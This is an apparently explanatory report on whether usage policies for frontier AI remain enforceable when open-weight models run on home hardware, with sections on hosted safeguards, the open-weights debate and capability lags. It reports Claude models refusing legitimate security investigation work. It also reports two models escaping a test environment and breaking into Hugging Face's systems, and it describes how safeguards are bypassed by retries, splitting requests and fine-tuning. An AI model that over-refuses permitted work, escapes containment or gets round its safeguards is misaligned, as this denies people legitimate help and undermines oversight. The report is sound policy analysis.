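# Can usage policies for frontier AI stay meaningful when capable models run on consumer hardware?

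## What a usage policy controls, and what is lost when a model runs at home

A usage policy, often called an "acceptable use policy", is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what people may do with its model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. All 30 developers forbade illegal content, 26 named disinformation, 26 named harassment, and only 7 named weapons. The rules apply to users, not to the model's behavior, although developers commonly train their models to refuse requests that the policies forbid.

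What a developer can do about a breach depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A large model has billions of them, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. The weights of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay on servers that the developer or another company runs, and users send their requests there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open-source", but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of their developers publish only the weights, not the training code or data.

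Local inference means running a model on a machine that the user controls, without a provider. The main obstacle is memory, and the usual remedy is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits but somewhat reduces quality. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes reductions from 32 or 16 bits to as few as 3. For a model with 100 billion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage from about 200 gigabytes to about 50. The original version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, needed several servers, but the company Unsloth made quantised versions that ran on high-end consumer machines. Owners of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a hospital's vocabulary or remove its tendency to refuse requests.

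### A forbidden request on a hosted service

Suppose someone wants to break into a firm's server and asks a chatbot for a program that exploits a flaw in the server's software. Anthropic publishes enough about its enforcement for us to trace how it would handle that request from start to finish.

The person has already accepted a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the usage policy and make account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers "anyone who submits inputs" to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller. It forbids exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, and it exempts research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. So whether this request breaks the rule depends on whether the owner has given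 permission, which may not be clear from the request.

The next control is the model's trained refusal. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise and decline attempts to produce malicious code (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). The results of this training are stored in the model's weights. Trained refusal can fail, because users find unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to answer anyway.

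For that reason the company puts filters around the model as well. It calls them classifiers: smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and can stop a response. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with its strictest cyber classifiers up to that time. Anthropic trained them to sort requests about computer security into four categories:

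- **Prohibited use** covers ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and ways of evading antivirus software. Defenders do some of these things too, but attackers gain far more from them, and Anthropic means to block them all.
- **High-risk dual use** covers penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and moving from one machine to the next inside a network. Security professionals do this work every day. Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
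- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to study it. Any block here is probably an error.

The request for an exploit is high-risk dual use, so the classifier should block it. It should also block the same request from a tester hired to check a client's server. Anthropic accepts such errors deliberately. It sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that lets fewer harmful ones through. A tester can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser settings. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a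 less capable model.

An attacker might split the exploit into twenty questions that each look innocent, but the host can look for this in its records. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns that appear only across a whole account. With Fable 5, it also began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that its staff could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this change as harmful to its relations with customers.

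If staff or software find a violation, the company can warn the user or slow, suspend or close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025 and 52,000 appeals, about 1,700 of which succeeded. These numbers show that enforcement happens on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that it stops people, since the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, and someone who loses one account may open another.

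The host's last resort is to withdraw the model, and Anthropic had to do so within days of releasing Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws, but the company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms in routine coding. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, every user got the repaired version at the same time.

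Hosted models can still be misused. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and Michigan Public reports that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence. A fair comparison is between a model at home and a hosted service whose provider catches a good deal of misuse, misses some, and can respond when it learns what it missed.

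### The same request on a downloaded copy

The same person could instead download an open-weight model and type the request into it at home, even with the internet connection off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists four things the developer can then no longer do: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access, and withdraw the model. All four losses are permanent, because monitoring, classifiers and bans work only where the developer controls access to the model.

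| Step | Hosted service | Copy at home |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and account | The user accepts a contract and has an account | No account with the developer; a licence and sometimes a usage policy |
| Trained refusal | Present | Present, but the user can try again or train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The host applies them | Absent unless the user chooses to run them |
| Logs and investigation | The host keeps and studies records | The developer sees nothing |
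| Warnings and bans | The host can cut the user off | The developer has nothing to cut off |
| Repairs | The host updates the model for everyone | The developer can offer a new version, which the user can ignore |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | The developer can stop its own downloads; existing copies keep working |

There are degrees of access between a secret model and a fully open one, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the dividing line where the weights become publicly available. Before that point, the developer can still reverse its decisions about access. Afterwards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, another party can fine-tune the model, quantise it, build it into an autonomous agent with access to tools and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. When OpenAI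 published two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

Trained refusal is the only technical safeguard that remains when someone downloads a model's weights, and at present it is weak. When UK AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, mostly on reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A hosted service's monitoring team can notice repeated attempts at a refused task, whereas someone running the model at home can retry unmonitored for the cost of a little electricity. Users can also remove refusals altogether, and researchers don't yet know how far better training could prevent that.

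Some developers publish filters along with their weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) calls such add-ons trivial to disable, but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as components for companies that build products. Fixing or withdrawing a model after release works only slightly better. A developer can slow its spread by taking down the download page, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can roll back the copies already downloaded, and that people may have uploaded some of them elsewhere.

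The only formal control left is the licence, which often contains no rule against writing exploits. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, in January 2026. They found an explicit licence for 85% and a usage policy for only 21.2%. The second figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba publishes a usage policy but does not mention it in the models' documentation or licences. Even counting those, about three in five had no usage policy. Where a policy exists, its legal standing is often doubtful, and the developer usually has no practical way to learn of a breach.

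A person running a model at home also avoids the host's mistakes, so the hired tester whom Fable 5 would have blocked can do the job. A lawyer can work on a client's file, and a hospital can anonymise its radiology reports (one of the uses that Sokhansanj describes), without sending anything to an outside company. No provider can change the model or retire it. These benefits come from the absence of a provider, which also hides the person with the exploit. A measure that let the developer see that person would probably let it see the other users too.

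### Three senses of "meaningful"

Whether a usage policy stays meaningful when a model runs at home depends on what "meaningful" means. A policy may be legally binding, so that a court would hold a user to it. It may be enforceable in practice, so that somebody can detect a breach and stop or penalize it. Or it may change what people do.

These come apart more easily than one might expect. A classifier blocks the request for an exploit whether or not the terms of service would stand up in court, so a host can enforce a rule that has no legal force. The opposite happens with a sound licence on a downloaded model: the developer could sue, but never learns that there is anything to sue over. Klyman found that open-weight developers with policies listed more prohibited uses on average than closed ones, 24.5 against 20, and suggests as one possible reason that a prohibition costs less when the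 developer cannot enforce it against individuals. (Another is that many of them reuse standard licences with long lists.)

The third sense is the hardest to measure. Klyman observes that most users are not bad actors and may follow an unenforced policy because they have no interest in forbidden content. That is surely right, but someone who never wanted to write ransomware would not write it without the policy either. If the rules change behaviour, they do so among people who might otherwise break them: the curious, the careless and those who did not know a use was forbidden. Klyman doubts that policies fundamentally change what the average individual does.

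Klyman expects companies, by contrast, to comply even with the usage policies of open-weight models, because a breach carries legal risk. Developers' behaviour offers some indirect support for this. Klyman suggests that developers who want many business customers may leave out usage policies, since a customer's cautious lawyers could recommend a model without restrictions. Developers would have little reason to worry about this if companies ignored the policies.

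A company that runs open weights is also much easier to find than a private person, because large models in data centres require investment and premises, as Sokhansanj notes, and a home laptop does not. A cloud host that offers an open-weight model can keep accounts and logs and cut off access, so it can restore most of the controls over its customers that the developer gave up. OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match its hosted service. But in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that hosts had used the available tools to enforce other developers' policies.

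So the rules can be enforced when a model runs on a rented server but not when the same weights run on a gaming PC. The users easiest to hold to the rules are also the least worrying. Anthropic, which sells hosted models and so has a stake in the matter, made a similar point in July 2026 when it argued against barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It said such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

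## Three views of what should follow

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports soon followed that Washington might ban Chinese models, and on 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

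Both sides of that quarrel accept that publication can't be undone, and even the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They disagree about what to do next, and the answers fall roughly into three groups. People who hold the release-control view want developers or governments to control dangerous capabilities before the weights are released, because they expect little to work afterwards. Supporters of the open-weights view would leave weights open and use law and better defences against harmful conduct. Those who hold the layered view think partial controls on weights, distributors and hardware are worth having together, even though none is fully effective. Several of the main participants don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

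### Control before publication

The case for release control is that a developer can't take back published weights if it later finds that they help people build weapons. If it withholds weights that turn out to be harmless, it loses some time but can still publish them. So if the possible harm is large enough, an unsure developer should wait, even when it thinks the model is probably safe. This argument doesn't assume that most open models are dangerous, but it does require tests that can identify the dangerous ones reasonably well, because otherwise developers would have to wait indefinitely.

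GLM-5.3 best fits the argument. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, launched the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing with vetted security partners. Baptista and Chen reported in a news story that Z.ai also meant to strengthen the safeguards and keep the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Once the weights were out, researchers at Anthropic attacked the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals, so these figures probably understate the problem.

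In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model of similar skill. It built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards put significantly more hacking capability within reach of criminals, though they grant that defenders can use it too.

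Criminals may gain more from a model they can run privately than from a better one on somebody else's server. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which suggests that a tool for writing better exploits would change little on its own. Agents that help at every stage, from breaking in to spreading through the victim's network, could change a lot, especially with no provider monitoring their use.

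Given all this, Anthropic's proposal is fairly mild. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's July statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (roughly, alignment is whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). This testing would be mandatory, but less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. To work, the testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government's cooperation. Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

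Amodei's strongest argument against open release also concerns biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers. He doesn't claim to know that this will happen, and wants to settle the question by testing.

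In his statement, he doesn't specify what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the test. If the developer can't publish it, the rule bans some open models but not open models as a category, and if the developer can still publish it, the test only provides information.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar warning on 17 August in *The Defender's Window* but drew a different conclusion. He noted that companies had released open-weight models with hacking skills only a few months behind the frontier, and he expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies that model as GLM-5.3. But the warning takes up one paragraph of a long post, and he never asked anyone to hold back weights. He urged organisations to move quickly to give their security teams AI agents, scan their own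 systems and work through the flaws they already know about. When he had ChatGPT check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour or so. OpenAI restricts its own models' hacking capabilities to trusted defenders, so Brockman accepts control before release for his company's models without demanding it of others.

### Open weights and better defences

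The July letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full, began with 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Much of it is about the economic benefits of open weights, which let startups and hospitals build on an advanced model without training one and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier.

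On safety, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if a few companies hold all the advanced systems, each becomes a single point of failure. They point to open-source software, where many people looking at the code have found and fixed flaws. They ask the government to pay for shared research resources and to avoid "premature restrictions", but give no test for when a restriction would stop being premature.

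They got a good example that same month, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. As Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts, Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help investigate. The models refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one. The company then worked out how the intrusion had happened using a quantised version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another team whose security requests Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned down. Programmes for verified professionals might solve part of this problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

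Brookings also argues that restriction would fail abroad, because Chinese open-weight models are very good and people elsewhere will use the best model they can get, whatever Washington decides. American rules that penalise open weights would then leave the open-weight market to foreign developers and concentrate power at home in a handful of closed providers, which could shape regulations in their own favour. The commentary compares this with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which kept the cars out of the United States while their makers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison works against a trade ban but is less persuasive against a rule aimed only at models that help people make weapons, because such models could help someone start a pandemic and electric cars pose no comparable danger.

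The lack of oversight is what attracts dissidents to local models. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines an activist planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company holds a record of her questions, and a government can request it or a spy can steal it. She also may not be able to pay for an account, since closed services usually require a card from a bank they trust. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of activists to use AI assistants. Gladstein has seen them build tools for organising protests and for helping the families of political prisoners, but concedes that local AI is still early and that models small enough for a phone can't run the personal agents these activists need. So for now the privacy argument applies best to people who can afford a powerful computer.

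Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more generally against "nonproliferation" in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They borrow the word from nuclear policy to describe attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. They also think the limits make society more fragile, since a flaw in one of a few dominant models would affect everything built on it. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would put the main defences against phishing in places like email filters and web browsers.

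Resilience takes time to build, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, has argued that there is some time available. In a 2025 essay against nonproliferation, she introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a few well-funded companies can first build a model with a new capability and when many people can have it. Access spreads as methods and chips improve and costs fall. Toner would use the buffer to prepare defences, because keeping the capability scarce becomes harder every year.

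Project Glasswing looks like this idea in practice. Defenders had roughly five months with Mythos Preview before Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and Brockman's "window" is much the same interval. UK AISI also treats the lag as time for people with access to closed systems to act. The institute put it at four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An industry letter on OpenAI's site suggests how to use such time. It says AI companies should give model access, money and hands-on help to under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure.

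The buffer exists only while the first model with a capability stays closed. If an open-weight developer reached that capability first, attackers and defenders would gain access to it on the same day. Delaying the release of weights lengthens the buffer, so Toner's argument can support a temporary hold on weights even though it counts against a permanent one.

### Partial controls that add up

A temporary hold, like many other measures, may help even though it is not a complete solution. If a safeguard in the weights, a distributor's rule and a check in the hardware each stopped half of all attempts to misuse a model, and the three failed independently, one attempt in eight would get past all of them. People who are bored, curious or impatient may give up at the first obstacle, leaving investigators with fewer cases to pursue.

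The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that the layers are independent. Someone who knows how to strip out a model's refusals probably also knows where to find a copy that a distributor has taken down. Only one person needs the skill, because once somebody uploads a version without refusals, everyone else can download it as easily as the original. The layered view therefore depends heavily on whether distributors can make such versions harder to find.

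Stephen Casper and many co-authors set out the technical side in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025). They value open weights for research, transparency and spreading power more widely, and list 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring models after release. Evaluation, for example, has to cover what a model can do after an adversary has altered it, because the altered version may be the one that causes harm. They acknowledge that the field is young, and their research agenda supports the claim that partial measures deserve work more than the claim that they already succeed.

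*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) would move much of the control from the weights to the machines that run them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the position of poorer countries. By one count Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips AI needs. For many of the others, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI they control. If richer countries cut off access and offer nothing in its place, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. The paradox is that a policy meant to improve safety would then push activity where nobody can audit it.

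Offering a monitored and subsidised cloud service alongside the restrictions would keep more of that activity visible, although people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers to let the weights circulate and put the checks in the chips. A chip could produce cryptographic proof of what it is running, and the hardware could limit large jobs that lacked such proof. An international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the system.

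Gomes doesn't expect hardware to be enough, and matches five threats to measures in hardware, software, institutions and liability law. To counter the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning, for example, chips would log training runs, developers would retest models after modification, regulators would require adversarial testing, and companies that deployed an altered model would be liable for the damage. No single layer covers every threat. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial actors a reason to behave but doesn't address non-commercial misuse, which is most of the concern about models on home computers.

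Some of the paper's evidence fits poorly with this proposal. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, to show that people get round access restrictions. But that was a restriction on hardware, the layer that Gomes wants to rely on. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that workers ignore company rules, but it is little evidence that they would move to unsupervised local models. Gomes acknowledges that computers people already own can't attest to anything they weren't built to attest to.

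Other proposals combine controls in less ambitious ways. AI labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that Congress grant it to labs that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, and developers would then have American models to build on. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks rules should depend on what a model can do and which controls are enforceable, rather than on openness alone. It finds the concerns about hacking credible but doubts that restricted access would stop sophisticated attackers, so it also wants institutions to prepare for a world in which powerful AI is common.

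### Who stands to gain

Capable free models threaten Anthropic's business. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and by July it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accuse the company of using safety to suppress competition. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. Lawfare repeats a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The claim isn't about a specific lab, so it's weak evidence against any one of them.

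The signatories of the July letter also have plenty to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Cloud companies such as Together AI and Fireworks earn money by hosting models that others paid to train. Dell, Lenovo, AMD and Intel sell computers or processors, and Ollama and LM Studio make software for running models at home. Hugging Face distributes the weights, and Nvidia has since acquired it, according to Gladstein. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

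That changed when OpenAI and Google signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI among the later signatories. Amazon signed too, although *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (State of AI, 2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor. So whether a company sells closed models isn't enough to predict its position. Signing may have committed OpenAI and Google to little, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish weights.

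The layered view also has commercial stakes, though smaller ones. Independent evaluators would get work from mandatory evaluations, law firms would advise on the new rules, and chip makers could sell new hardware if attestation became compulsory. Under the Manhattan Institute's trade, the large labs would get antitrust protection. Researchers who call for a science of safer open weights would presumably want funding for it.

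### Where the views divide on facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy is worth or how much power a few companies should hold. Much of the rest turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- How long does a dangerous capability take to get from a closed model to a machine that someone can own, and can defenders do enough in that time?
- Do people who want to cause harm move to local models, and do they achieve more with them than they could have otherwise? By early October 2026 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites.
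- Does wide access help defenders more than attackers, and is the answer different for software and for biology?
- Can one country, or several, keep weights from spreading when developers elsewhere are willing to publish?
- Can developers build safeguards that survive fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights?
- Can licences, distributors or chips stop enough misuse to justify their cost to everyone else?

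## How long frontier capabilities take to reach home machines

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, but few people could run it on their own computers because it has 753 billion weights. A capability reaches home computers in two steps. First an open-weight developer matches the closed model, and then someone fits the same capability into a model small enough to run at home. Most published figures cover only the time the first step takes, although people often cite them in arguments about home computers.

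After the first delay, people can run the model on rented servers. Only after the second can they do without a host.

### What fits on a home machine

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits, 32 billion weights take up 16 GB, which fits on a 32 GB gaming card and leaves room for the text the model is working on. GLM-5.3 needs about 377 GB at 4 bits. Fitting it on the same card would require storing each weight in about a third of a bit.

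The table applies this formula to several open models. The model sizes come from Blanco for the two GLM-5.3 versions, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) for GLM-5.2, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) for Kimi K3.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | Gaming card with 32 GB |
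| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 161 GB | Desktop with 256 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | Desktop with 512 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | Desktop with 512 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Several large machines linked together |

Blanco found that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, had 441,000 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for the full model. Unsloth's quantised copies of the full model had another 75,000. Nobody knows how many of these downloads ended up on home machines.

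Speed is the other constraint. To produce a token (a word or part of one), the machine must read the weights it uses from memory, so its top speed is the memory's bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights per token, which take up 20 GB at 4 bits each. Memory that delivers 800 GB per second therefore allows at most 40 tokens per second, and real speeds are lower. This design makes the model faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different weights.

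A computer without enough memory for a model can read the weights from a drive as needed. At 5 GB per second, each token takes about four seconds. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task, which would take 18 minutes at 40 tokens per second and two days when reading the weights from the drive.

### From closed models to open weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the publication of a model's weights and the earlier public release of the first closed model to score at least as high on a general index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. There is no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days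 behind in early 2025.

The choice of dates makes a large difference. By 3 December the figure for K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93, because Raschka now counted back from that day instead of the day of release. Starting from public release also leaves out the time when a company has a model but outsiders can't use it, which matters a great deal for a restricted model like Mythos Preview.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months. In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So on general ability, open-weight models have stayed close behind the frontier without steadily catching up.

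The gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, while the July 2026 estimate is 4 to 7 months. The newer estimate comes from two kinds of test, one of which is a set of 70 short tasks. These range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

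For the other kind of test, UK AISI builds simulated company networks that a model has to attack without human help. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep to a long plan.

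The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, reached a similar result with its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Kimi K3, by contrast, lags further in cyberattack ability than in general capability. Raschka's general index puts it about three months behind, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the best closed models on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit it builds from each. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals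 in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The best closed models gained full control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

The news site The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, which would have taught it little about exploits. American officials have accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way, but this explanation is still a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, a short lag on a general index doesn't mean that a particular dangerous skill will arrive equally fast.

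GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap on hacking. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a lag of about five months, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer figure from Epoch's hacking index. The two figures may not conflict, because they may count from different dates. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the same result as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counted back from late October, that is late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, and about two of those months passed after Z.ai published the weights.

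### From open weights to a gaming card

The best-known estimate for home machines dates from 2025 and is now old. Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models that fit on one top gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The open models trailed by 6 to 12 months on two sets of exam questions, a combined index, and a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers.

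One of them was a Qwen3 model with about 31 billion weights, which Alibaba released in July 2025. According to Epoch's data, closed models had first matched or passed its score on each of the four measures six to eight months earlier. A developer can train a model on material resembling a benchmark's questions, but it is harder to prepare a model for votes from people who ask whatever they like. Because the measures agree, the result is less likely to have come entirely from tuning to benchmarks.

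Epoch's data from May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which would fit on the same card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 when it came out in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. If open-weight models of any size were four months behind on average, needing to fit on a gaming card added about six months to the lag.

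This estimate could be off by many months because the small model's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151. Epoch also tested a version running on Alibaba's servers, and a 4-bit copy on a home machine may score somewhat lower. The gap is 14 months if counted from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights scored only 1.2 points higher than the small one, which has less than a tenth as many weights. If the index measures the abilities that matter, the owner of a gaming card loses very little by using the small model. But large models may be better at something important that the index misses, in which case the true delay is longer.

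Falling prices are another, less direct source of evidence about the second delay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the lowest prices cloud providers charged for models between April 2024 and October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Some of this drop came from competition and cheaper chips, which don't help a model fit on a graphics card someone already owns. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given score by about a factor of three per year.

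If memory needs fell at the same rate as computation, GLM-5.3's 377 GB would shrink to 32 GB in a little over two years, much longer than the six months from the Qwen comparison. Both figures are uncertain. Computation and memory needs don't have to fall together, and a mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory.

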